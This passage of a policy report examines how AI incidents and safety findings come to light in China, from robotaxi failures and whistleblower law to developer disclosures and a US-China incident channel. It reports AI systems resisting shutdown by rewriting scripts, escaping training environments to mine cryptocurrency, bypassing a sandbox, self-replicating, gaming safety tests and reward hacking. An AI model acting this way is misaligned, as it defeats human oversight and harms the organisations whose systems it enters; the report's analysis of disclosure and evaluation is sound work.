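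The regulators acted quickly. *China Bans 'Smart' and 'Autonomous' Driving Terms in Vehicle Ads* (Zhang Xinyue, 2025) reports that nearly 60 carmakers' representatives attended the April meeting. According to Caixin (2025), MIIT told them to stop calling driver-assistance features "autonomous driving", to test software updates rigorously and to seek approval for them. *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (OECD, 2025) reports that regulators were finalising stricter safety rules for these systems by July.

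The recall was the most informative official disclosure. Xiaomi recalled 116,887 cars because their highway-assistance software might not adequately recognise or respond to extreme situations (OECD, *Xiaomi Recalls Over 116,000 SU7 EVs*, 2025). It would fix the problem with a software update. The public learns from a recall which product has a defect and what the danger is, but a recall is not a finding about what caused a particular crash.

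China's vehicle recall system makes this kind of notice routine, but there is no equivalent for chatbots and software agents. If there were, the market regulator might have to disclose that a version of an agent could break into other computers, and how many customers were using it.

In the same month as the recall, six government and Party departments began a three-month campaign against misconduct in online content about the car industry. Its targets included exaggerated advertising, which had been a problem before the crash, and malicious attacks on carmakers. Car owners could not be sure that officials would distinguish genuine complaints from malicious attacks.

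### The Wuhan robotaxi failure

A year after the Xiaomi crash, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports that the vehicles were blocking traffic at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Early the next day, the police issued a statement that provisionally blamed a system failure and reported no injuries. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a traffic officer put the number of vehicles at 100 or more.

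Passengers supplied much of the detail, and their experiences differed. In FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026), one said that customer service answered the car's SOS button within about 15 seconds and that the door opened normally. In iFeng Tech's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), another said that the system repeatedly cut off emergency calls and that customer service answered only after more than 20 attempts.

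Chinese journalists treated the failure as serious. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, published by the Chinese outlet Jiemian, Wang (2026) wrote that system-wide failures may be harder for robotaxi companies than isolated accidents. Bamboo Works reported that on 14 April three ministries called for self-inspections across the country. By the end of the month the government had also suspended new licences for highly automated vehicles, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

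An official explanation of the cause has been harder to get. On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised to publish the results of the investigation and the corrective work. The service returned to some outlying areas in early August. FintecDaily reported that, a month later, Baidu still had not disclosed what caused the failure or what it had changed. The city does not seem to have published its findings either.

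The commentary *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), on Phoenix's technology site, attributes the failure to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a safety rule that made each car stop where it was. It also reports several rear-end collisions and passengers stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. A draft mandatory standard, completed on 16 June, would require cars to handle a lost connection safely by themselves. Regulators therefore probably understand fairly well what went wrong, and other robotaxi companies can learn the main lesson from the standard, but passengers have had to rely on commentators for an explanation.

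### The harms that officials publicise

Chinese officials publish a lot about harm involving AI, mostly about people misusing ordinary tools. In September 2026 the CAC announced that a national campaign had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. According to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), the targets were false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and content that harms children.

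A few of the published examples were closer to product failures, such as platforms hosting AI agents that produced sexually explicit dialogue, but these were still cases of illegal content. The campaign did not count models that deceived their developers or agents that broke into computers, so its figures provide no basis for estimating how often Chinese companies find such behavior.

The police ministry chose similar cases. The ten it publicised on 24 November 2026 included a man who had used AI to make a video of a glass-bottomed bridge collapsing and another who had used it to make images of himself in police uniform, according to Global Times' *China's MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026). These harms are real, but they are also easy to publicise because an offender is to blame and the police have already caught him.

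### When AI harms do come out

The Xiaomi and Wuhan cases are good evidence that Chinese censors do not suppress all bad news about AI. In both cases, public attention led a company or an official to comment publicly within days, and regulators then tightened the rules.

The press can also disclose more than the police. After a Xiaomi SU7 crashed and burned in Chengdu in October 2025, the police statement did not identify the model, but Chinese media and bystanders' videos did, according to Bloomberg's *Fatal Xiaomi EV Crash Renews Scrutiny on Door Handle Design* (2025). Four months later the Chinese magazine Caixin obtained the forensic report and published technical evidence that was awkward for Xiaomi, a powerful technology company. Investigators had found that the driver was speeding but died from the fire rather than the impact, according to City News Service's *Xiaomi SU7 Ultra Hit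 203 km/h Before Fiery Fatal Crash* (2026). Assisted driving was not the issue in this crash.

Court cases also expose some failures. In a case that became public in January 2026, a chatbot gave a user false information about a university, then promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued in the Hangzhou Internet Court and lost, but the public learned what the chatbot had done and why the court did not hold the company liable. However, people can sue only over harm they know about, and Chinese courts publish fewer judgments than they used to.

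All these cases involved something outsiders could see, and critics mainly targeted a company rather than the government. But platforms can delete discussion of accidents that embarrass officials. HRIC reported in July 2026 that Chinese social media platforms had removed all mention of a light aircraft hitting Beijing's tallest building. Posts asking why a dam in Guangxi had failed a year after an expensive safety upgrade also disappeared.

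Case B falls between these examples. Some of the online retailer's customers would post the notices they received, and newspapers could probably report that part. The power company is more sensitive, because people would ask why the authorities had not protected it. Propaganda officials could well allow stories about the retailer while telling editors to use only the official statement on the electricity supply.

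### What an employee can safely say

An employee could start the story in Case A, but would take on considerable legal risk.

Chinese AI engineers commonly sign confidentiality agreements, which the Labour Contract Law permits. The law also lets companies stop senior technical staff from joining a competitor for up to two years after they leave. An employee who reveals trade secrets, such as unpublished test results, can face a civil claim or, in serious cases, prison, normally for a maximum of ten years. Illegally supplying trade secrets to foreign organisations or people is a separate offence, even if it doesn't cause heavy losses. This offence could apply to an engineer who sends test results to a foreign newspaper, even if nobody considers the results a state secret.

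A 2020 draft of China's trade secret rules would have excused employees who had to disclose secrets to protect public safety or expose crimes, but it expected those who reported to the authorities to submit the secrets confidentially. An engineer considering relying on such an exception would need legal advice on how much of it survives in the regulations now in force.

Reporting to the state is safer than speaking publicly. The CAC runs hotlines for illegal content and cybersecurity incidents. The Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report conduct that endangers networks, and requires the authorities to keep the person's details confidential and protect their lawful rights. Article 9 of the Emergency Response Law similarly protects people who complain that somebody has failed in their emergency duties, and requires officials to investigate and tell the complainant the result.

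The State Council went further in 2019 by calling for systems to reward and strictly protect insiders who report serious violations or major hidden risks. Market regulators can now pay up to 1 million yuan for a report of a major violation. An internal safety finding probably would not qualify, because the developer in Case A may not have broken any rule.

Legal protections against retaliation mostly bind officials. The Criminal Law punishes state employees who abuse their power to retaliate against someone who reports wrongdoing, but that offence does not cover a private manager who sidelines an engineer. An engineer who is unlawfully dismissed can seek reinstatement or compensation, normally twice the standard severance pay, which is little for someone who may never work at a leading laboratory again.

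China has no general law protecting employees who take a safety concern to the press. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of large AI developers when they report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company, but it does not clearly protect those who go to the press. Still, an American engineer can expect a newspaper to be free to print the story.

Some Chinese employees speak out anyway. In July 2025 an anonymous writer who claimed to work on Huawei's Pangu models published an account on GitHub, an American site for sharing code. The writer accused colleagues of copying rival models and passing them off as their own, shortly after Huawei's laboratory had denied a similar accusation. The post alleged dishonesty rather than a safety problem, and outsiders could not easily verify it. It spread widely, which suggests that an engineer who reported a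 more serious problem could find an audience.

In Case A, an engineer whose managers decided to hide the result would probably do best to report it to the CAC. The agency could question the developer and demand an explanation without telling the public. It would have to keep the engineer's name confidential, but if only six people had seen the test, the company could probably guess who had reported it.

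## What Chinese developers have disclosed so far

Chinese AI companies rarely publish what they learn about a particular model's dangers, though several did so in the autumn of 2026. The few disclosures include some that no rule clearly required and that could easily have embarrassed the company. One of these described an agent that left its training environment and mined cryptocurrency.

### Counting the releases

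To measure how much these companies publish, SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine of them released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The nine were Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.AI. The table uses figures from China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report on the study. The two middle rows come from subtracting one published figure from another.

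| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result tied to the model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result tied to the model, after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no result tied to the model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The headline figure of 3.6% combines the first two rows. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes these releases as "accompanied by" a safety report. That is too generous, because most of the results came out after the model's release.

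SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it could match the result to a specific model, so a general statement that a company tests its models would not qualify. But a single score for refusing abusive requests would apparently count as much as a long report on loss of control.

The 857 releases average about 95 per company, or one every three weeks, so SemiAnalysis almost certainly counted small, specialised and updated versions as well as flagships. A small language model from 2021, for example, does not need a loss-of-control report. But even if only 50 of the releases were powerful enough to deserve serious testing before launch, and all nine early results belonged to those 50, developers would still have published results in time for fewer than one in five of them.

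Counting by release also treats large and small firms differently. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models in many sizes, each of which can add to the total, while a start-up with few models can noticeably change its percentage with one report. A company's size seems to be a poor guide to its openness. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from an American non-profit, rates the start-up Z.AI as more transparent than its Chinese peers. But Tencent, one of the largest companies in the group, published one of the most detailed safety documents two months after the count ended.

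China Economic Review notes that companies could have run tests privately. Private testing is very likely for any of the 813 models that powered public chatbots after filing began in 2023, but those tests mostly concern content, and the research exemption means some models don't need them at all.

At least one company has also privately run tests closer to the subject of Case A. Citing one unnamed person familiar with the matter, Chow reported in the South China Morning Post article *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks'* that DeepSeek had evaluated its models internally for frontier risks. Chow added that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, did not announce the findings of these evaluations.

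### The ROME agent

The most striking disclosure is in *Let It Flow*, a technical paper that a team linked to Alibaba published in December 2025 under the name "ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team". *Let It Flow* describes ROME, an agent for programming and other computer work that the team built on one of the Qwen models.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach internal network resources, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The engineers first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred, and when they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

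The agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside address and diverted processors from its own training to mining cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do either, and its tasks didn't require it. The team concluded that the behaviour had emerged during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success.

The account is public but easy to miss. The abstract covers the system's components and benchmark scores but not the episode, which appears about 15 pages in, in a section on training data. There, the team uses it to explain why it collected examples of safe and unsafe behaviour and built a system to attack its own agent and find weaknesses. In an unusually frank passage, the team concludes that current models are "markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability".

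ROME goes further than Case A because the agent's actions reached beyond its test environment. The team probably still had no duty to report it unless the losses reached the threshold in the incident reporting Measures. Those losses seem to have fallen mainly on the company itself.

The team had reasons to keep quiet. Chinese authorities have been trying to end cryptocurrency mining since 2021, and the paper mentions "clear legal and reputational exposure". The team still published it publicly and in English. ROME is therefore a good counterexample to the idea that Chinese developers cannot publish evidence of a model evading control. It is weaker evidence of what a company would do if the same thing happened with its flagship model, since ROME was fairly small and the team could present the problem as one it was already working on.

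### Z.AI's warning about GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced its finding much more prominently. In August 2026 it warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would delay publishing the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that in the meantime only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments.

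Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, it came behind only those two among the models Z.AI tested. It did less well on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it answered 42.3% of the questions, behind some older American models.

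Z.AI promoted its models alongside the warning. On the same day, it opened a website that credited them with finding more than 2,400 security flaws, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Security companies are likely to see a warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking as an advertisement. The warning may still be sincere, since even a short delay is a disadvantage in such a competitive market, but its promotional value helps explain why Z.AI announced this finding before publishing the weights rather than months afterwards.

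The announcement also shows how much a company can say about its model's hacking ability without breaking the vulnerability rules. Z.AI made part of its case on X, which China blocks, so foreigners could read it at least as easily as most Chinese users.

The two-week delay mainly gave defenders time to prepare. It was a short time in which to make a hacking model safe, and Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

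### DeepSeek's published tests

DeepSeek has gradually published more about safety. It released the weights of its R1 model for download in January 2025, and eight months later, in September, *Nature* published a paper on the model that included a safety assessment. DeepSeek rated the model's safety as moderate on its own and better with the company's filters.

In October 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing "reward hacking", in which an agent collects its reward without doing the task, for example by tampering with the test that checks its work. The ROME team also described how an agent can learn to exploit weaknesses in its evaluator. Companies may discuss reward hacking fairly openly because engineers regard it as an ordinary training problem. But an engineering paper on the subject can contain an unlabelled safety finding, because an agent that cheats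 on a programming exercise and one that disables its shutdown program are both getting round a limit that people set.

DeepSeek's biggest step toward disclosure was paying an outside evaluator, Concordia AI, to assess one of its models for risks. The resulting report, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), came out on 26 November. The two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results, and DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings. Concordia tested the model for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control, and compared it with its predecessor and with leading models from Z.AI, Moonshot and OpenAI.

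They found that the model's dangerous capabilities were weaker than those of the best models in all five areas. It could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself, so it probably could not cause Case B unaided. It beat human baselines in some biology tests and might help with laboratory troubleshooting.

The loss-of-control results are closest to Case A. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of relevant cases without external safeguards and in 12% with them. Deliberate attempts to get around the model's rules lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and the safeguards recovered between 18 and 47 points. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without these safeguards.

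DeepSeek paid for a public report showing that one of its models often resists shutdown. This is a real concession, and the contract terms make the results more credible than a self-assessment. But the number in the model's name appears to be a release date (V4.1 Flash-1017 came out on 17 October), which would put the report 15 weeks after launch. SemiAnalysis would not count that as a result published at or before launch. The evaluators also had no role inside DeepSeek and tested the model through the same kind of connection a customer would use.

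### Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba

Tencent published its report closer to launch. Tencent (2026) announced its Hy4 model on 4 November and promised to publish the weights and system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks, within days. It then published an 81-page document with outside evaluations of frontier risks, which Thorbecke calls a first for a major Chinese AI company. Whether the document came out at launch depends on whether "launch" means the announcement or the release of the weights.

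Tencent also took the opposite approach to Z.AI. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that the company limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to make the model less useful to attackers. Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 had bypassed the British AI Security Institute's sandbox in August, reduced the hacking ability of its later K3.1 Pro.

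Alibaba introduced new safeguards for its latest flagship model and did not publish the weights of a more powerful version. Withholding the weights may well have been the safest choice, but outsiders now need Alibaba's help to examine that version and check how dangerous it is.

These announcements mostly cover what a model can do or how it behaved in tests after launch, though the ROME team disclosed something that went wrong during training. None of them describes a released agent harming people or organisations outside the company.

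### What outsiders can learn for themselves

SaferAI, a French non-profit, could test Z.AI's GLM-5.2 without the company's consent because the model's weights are public. Beijing-based Fangcun AI, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, similarly tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 in October 2026. DeepSeek provided no money, free computing or special access, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

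Fangcun ran 34 evaluations. When the model was warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. It disabled the software in only 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. In a longer task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. It did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including some involving blackmail.

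The 39% is close to Concordia AI's 40%, but the groups tested different models in different ways, so the match is probably a coincidence. Both found that DeepSeek's models resist shutdown fairly often by default, and much less often with a safeguard or a clear instruction. Two Chinese organisations made these findings public within a month, though DeepSeek had commissioned only one of the tests.

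Other Chinese researchers compare many models at once. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform regularly tests leading models for risks of misuse and loss of control. In May 2026 its researchers reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August they reported that their risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

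The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is partly state-funded, has also published work of this kind. In 2025 its researchers gave agents based on 21 open and proprietary models realistic operations work, such as keeping an online service running under heavy load. More than half showed a marked tendency to make more copies of themselves than the job needed. The newsletter Import AI describes a separate, roughly 100-page study by the same laboratory, which tested about 20 Chinese and Western models and reached findings similar to those of Western researchers. Thorbecke mentions a third study, by a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University, which found the basic ingredients of loss of control in five leading open-weight models.

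State testers seem more reluctant to identify specific models or companies. In July 2025 CAICT, the research institute under MIIT, released assessments of 15 open coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.AI and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT put one model in the lowest risk category, three in the next and nine in the middle, which leaves two in higher categories. CAICT does not identify the models in most of its published results, so a company choosing an agent can learn that some Chinese models are risky but not which ones. *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the police announced in December 2026 that most of the AI companies they had inspected that year had problems with training data, but did not name any of them.

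Chinese evaluators may also test for different things than foreign ones. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, reports CAICT's view that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. There are exceptions, such as the independent work on shutdown and self-replication.

#### Tests that a model recognises

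A model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than usual. In June 2026, the laboratory Neo Research found that Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could detect when they were being tested, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that this awareness had risen from almost nothing to near the level of American models in a few months.

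Concordia AI and Fangcun both found signs that DeepSeek's models recognised when they were being tested. Concordia AI's evaluators often saw these signs in the shutdown test, so they advise caution in interpreting its result. The true rate of resistance to shutdown could be higher than 40% if the model behaved better because it was being tested, or lower if it treated an obviously artificial scenario as a game. The evaluators also found the model searching for answers directly or exploiting weaknesses in the test environment, which can make a model look more capable than it is.

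#### Unreleased models and internal records

Outside groups such as Concordia AI and Fangcun cannot test the unreleased model in Case A and may not even know it exists. This matters more as the gap between internal and public models grows.

Access to the finished model would not always be enough to explain a dangerous behaviour. The ROME team understood what its agent had done because it could compare firewall alerts with training records. The team later released ROME, but an outsider who downloaded it would have had neither the alerts nor the records, and might never have seen it try to mine cryptocurrency. Developers therefore hold the best evidence of how such behaviour arises, and other laboratories would need that evidence to prevent it in their own models.

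### Why companies publish so little

Legal restrictions explain less of the silence than they appear to. Secrecy law, the vulnerability rules and export controls are strictest on hacking ability, yet Z.AI, Tencent and Moonshot have all spoken publicly about it. Disclosure also increased in the autumn of 2026, even though the law had not become more permissive. If anything, the October export rules made it stricter. Lawyers may well have removed details from some of these announcements before they were published.

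Fear of officials fits the timing somewhat better. Xi warned about loss of control in July, and TC260 described models that resist shutdown in September. Tencent and DeepSeek then published outside evaluations in November. A company unsure whether the subject was politically safe could reasonably have taken these statements by officials as permission. The ROME paper doesn't fit this explanation because it came out seven months before Xi's speech.

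There is little direct evidence that Chinese developers are afraid to discuss AI safety in particular. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a September blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher. Liu broke off a remark about AI leading to communism because he worried that it would not get past the censors. But in the same post he wrote freely that AI would probably match his own work within a year, and that he felt he had no choice but to join a cruel arms race. The post cannot show whether fear has stopped anyone else from publishing a serious safety finding.

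Commercial interest is a better guide to which findings come out and when. Z.AI's hacking result made its model look powerful, and the company announced it before publishing the weights. A tendency to resist shutdown has no such appeal, and DeepSeek's figures on it came out months after launch, in a report that also found the model much safer than its predecessor. Thorough testing also takes time, which is scarce for companies that release a new model every few weeks.

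Some companies may simply have had little to publish. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites a Concordia AI count of 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, but says universities host most of the research groups. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter still reported ByteDance's safety department as new. A company with a small safety team cannot easily write an 81-page report. But Chow's account of DeepSeek's internal tests suggests that at least one developer had results and kept them private.

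Companies also have no duty to publish. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) discusses voluntary pledges on testing and transparency by 17 Chinese firms. Companies face no fine for breaking a voluntary pledge, and the SemiAnalysis figures suggest that the pledges did not make publication routine.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) thought that binding requirements, including incident reporting, gave Chinese firms stronger baseline accountability than Western firms on some measures. This is compatible with a publication rate of 3.6% because Chinese firms are accountable mainly to regulators.

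### The American comparison

American developers are selective too. OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, but it could hardly have kept the break-in quiet, because Hugging Face is well known and had its own evidence. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways, which undermined a reasonable written whistleblowing policy. In the 2025 index, reviewers complained that companies' disclosures neglected some important risks and that the companies' external reviewers were not truly independent. Concordia AI's terms with DeepSeek address at least part of the complaint about independence.

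American companies publish system cards for their flagships, but a fair comparison with the 3.6% would also count every minor American release, which would surely lower the American figure. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic routinely publish long safety documents with their main models, while Tencent's was newsworthy because it was unusual in China.

Part of the difference is now legal. Under California's SB 53, the largest frontier developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, though they can leave out trade secrets and sensitive security details. But OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing system cards years before the law took effect, so the law can't be the whole explanation. Both companies have large safety teams, and their customers and employees expect to see the results.

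Most of the 813 silent releases are therefore probably silent because developers had no duty or commercial reason to publish, and many had nothing alarming to disclose. Secrecy law and fear of officials are more likely to matter for a handful of serious findings, especially about attacks on Chinese networks, and publishing those would barely change the percentage. If China required a published safety summary at launch, as California does, the percentage would probably rise quickly, but a finding like the one in Case A could still stay inside the company for as long as the model was unreleased.

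## The China–US channel for AI incidents

China has agreed to one channel for telling a foreign government about AI incidents. China and the United States announced it in September 2026, and each government described it in a single sentence. As of early December, neither appears to have announced that the channel is working.

### From the May summit to the September agreement

Chinese and American officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, and reached no agreement. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start new talks at their summit in May 2026. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported in July that officials expected to meet in September, before Xi's planned visit to the United States on the 24th.

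US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and the proposal left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). A day later, Beijing had not said whether it would accept. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their regular trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026).

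Using the trade talks probably saved time, because the negotiators already knew each other. But a developer wouldn't normally report a dangerous model to the US Treasury or China's commerce ministry, so other agencies would have to supply the information for any warning.

### The American and Chinese texts

The White House published the American text late on 25 September as a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's sentences on AI. Xinhua published China's version on 26 September in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

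| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", or SI | Artificial intelligence |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two countries agreed to establish it |
| Next round | "By November 2026" | In November |
| The channel | "A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |

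The White House said the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua kept "artificial intelligence". The difference is probably unimportant. Trump wants the new term to replace the old one in all American documents, so both texts seem to cover the same technology.

Neither sentence contains a promise to warn anyone. Bessent went further in New York on 10 November, when he said the two sides had agreed to a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report. In Phoenix TV's account of the speech, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (凤凰网, 2026), Bessent only hoped to build a channel for risk notification with China.

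That account and Chinese commentary on the agreement use *tongbao*, the Chinese word for notification. Xinhua's Chinese text instead uses *goutong*, which means communication. Read strictly, Xinhua's wording means that China has agreed to have a communication channel with Washington, but not to use it when an incident occurs.

### Did the November round take place?

As of 17 November, neither government had announced a date for the next dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, Gilad Abiri still described it in Caixin as due that month. There seems to be no public report that a separate round took place.

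Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi wanted the two countries to communicate more about AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account mentions neither the channel nor a dialogue round. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump told NBC the two leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them.

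The next day Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than Biden and Xi's November 2024 understanding, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it does not address when either government would report an AI incident.

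Officials may count the Shenzhen meeting as the promised round. IANS had interpreted the White House's timetable as referring to that meeting, and Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue. Lower-ranking officials could also have met there without telling the press. So some talks on AI incidents may well have taken place, but neither side has said that they settled how the channel works. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

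### What the public documents leave open

China's negotiators apparently knew in September that the agreement was incomplete. In early October Yuyuan Tantian, the account affiliated with state television, cited someone involved on the Chinese side as saying that time had been very short and that the two countries would take up specific problems in November. The account argued in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the channel needed rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what to do if one side failed to report. None of these sensible proposals is public policy yet.

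**What counts as an incident.** Bessent spoke of "serious" incidents, and Yuyuan Tantian of models that escape or get out of control. Case B would qualify under almost any definition if the agent had broken into American computers. It is doubtful whether Case A would qualify, because the agreement covers "incidents" and doesn't mention test results.

Neither government has publicly named an office that would send or receive a warning through the channel, or said whether anyone would be on duty at night.

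The two texts are political announcements and set no penalty for failing to give notice of an incident. China accepts a much firmer duty in public health, where it must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an outbreak as a possible international emergency.

Bessent wants each side to notify the other of AI incidents quickly, but neither text sets a deadline. China's four-hour deadline for most network operators applies only to reports to Chinese authorities.

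The texts do not mention researchers, other companies or the public as recipients of incident information. Governments usually keep such messages confidential, so an American laboratory with a similar model would probably not learn of an incident unless the US government decided to tell it.

The channel also covers only China and the United States. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. If a Chinese model did the same, the agreement would give the Chinese government no reason to contact the Australian government. It would not protect the company in Singapore in Case B either.

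### How a warning would get out of China

Suppose the agent in Case B also enters an American hospital's network, and the agent's Chinese developer notices first. The developer can't use the channel directly because the channel is between governments. The table shows the likely route for a report. The middle column describes published rules, and the last column is inference.

| Step | What the published rules require | Where the warning could stop |
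|---|---|---|
| Developer to the provincial CAC office | A report within four hours if the incident is at least relatively major | The developer may decide that harm in America does not count |
| Provincial office to the national CAC | A report within one hour if the incident is major or worse | The office may grade the incident lower and keep it local |
| National CAC to the central leadership | No published procedure specific to AI incidents | Officials may wait until they know the cause |
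| Central leadership to Washington | No published procedure for using the channel | Another ministry may object, or relations may be bad that week |
| Washington to the hospital | No published rule on passing warnings on | American officials may want to protect their source |

The third step could be quick because CAC staff also serve the Party commission that Xi chairs. If the CAC were alarmed, it could bring the matter to the leadership without going through another ministry. The fourth step looks harder because the foreign ministry, the Ministry of State Security and perhaps the military would want a say, and few officials would admit a Chinese failure to the Americans on their own authority.

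Classification would not necessarily block the warning, because the State Secrets Law lets state bodies give secrets to foreigners under national rules. It could still delay the warning while officials decided what to remove. They might be able to leave out any description of the model and still send the network addresses the agent was using, which would help the hospital.

The hospital may also notice the break-in before anyone in China does. American officials would then use the channel to ask Beijing what was happening, and the CAC could question the developer. This use of the channel would depend on Beijing responding, but it may be the more common one, since a developer has no special view of the victims' networks.

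### The record of earlier crisis lines

China and the United States agreed to a hotline between their leaders in the late 1990s and have had a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008, but Beijing has often not answered. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

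China also cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In April 2001, when an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach anyone senior. Chinese leaders seem to withhold contact when they are angry. A crisis line run that way is most likely to fail when tensions are high and the other side could easily mistake an accident for an attack.

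China also made no public statement about the balloon until after the Pentagon had announced its presence, and no earlier private warning has come to light. Beijing said the balloon was a weather craft that had blown off course. If that was true, Beijing had days to warn that a Chinese machine was drifting out of control towards another country. If it was a spy balloon, as Washington maintained, a warning would have exposed the operation. Beijing would have the same reason to stay silent if an AI agent went astray while working for an intelligence agency.

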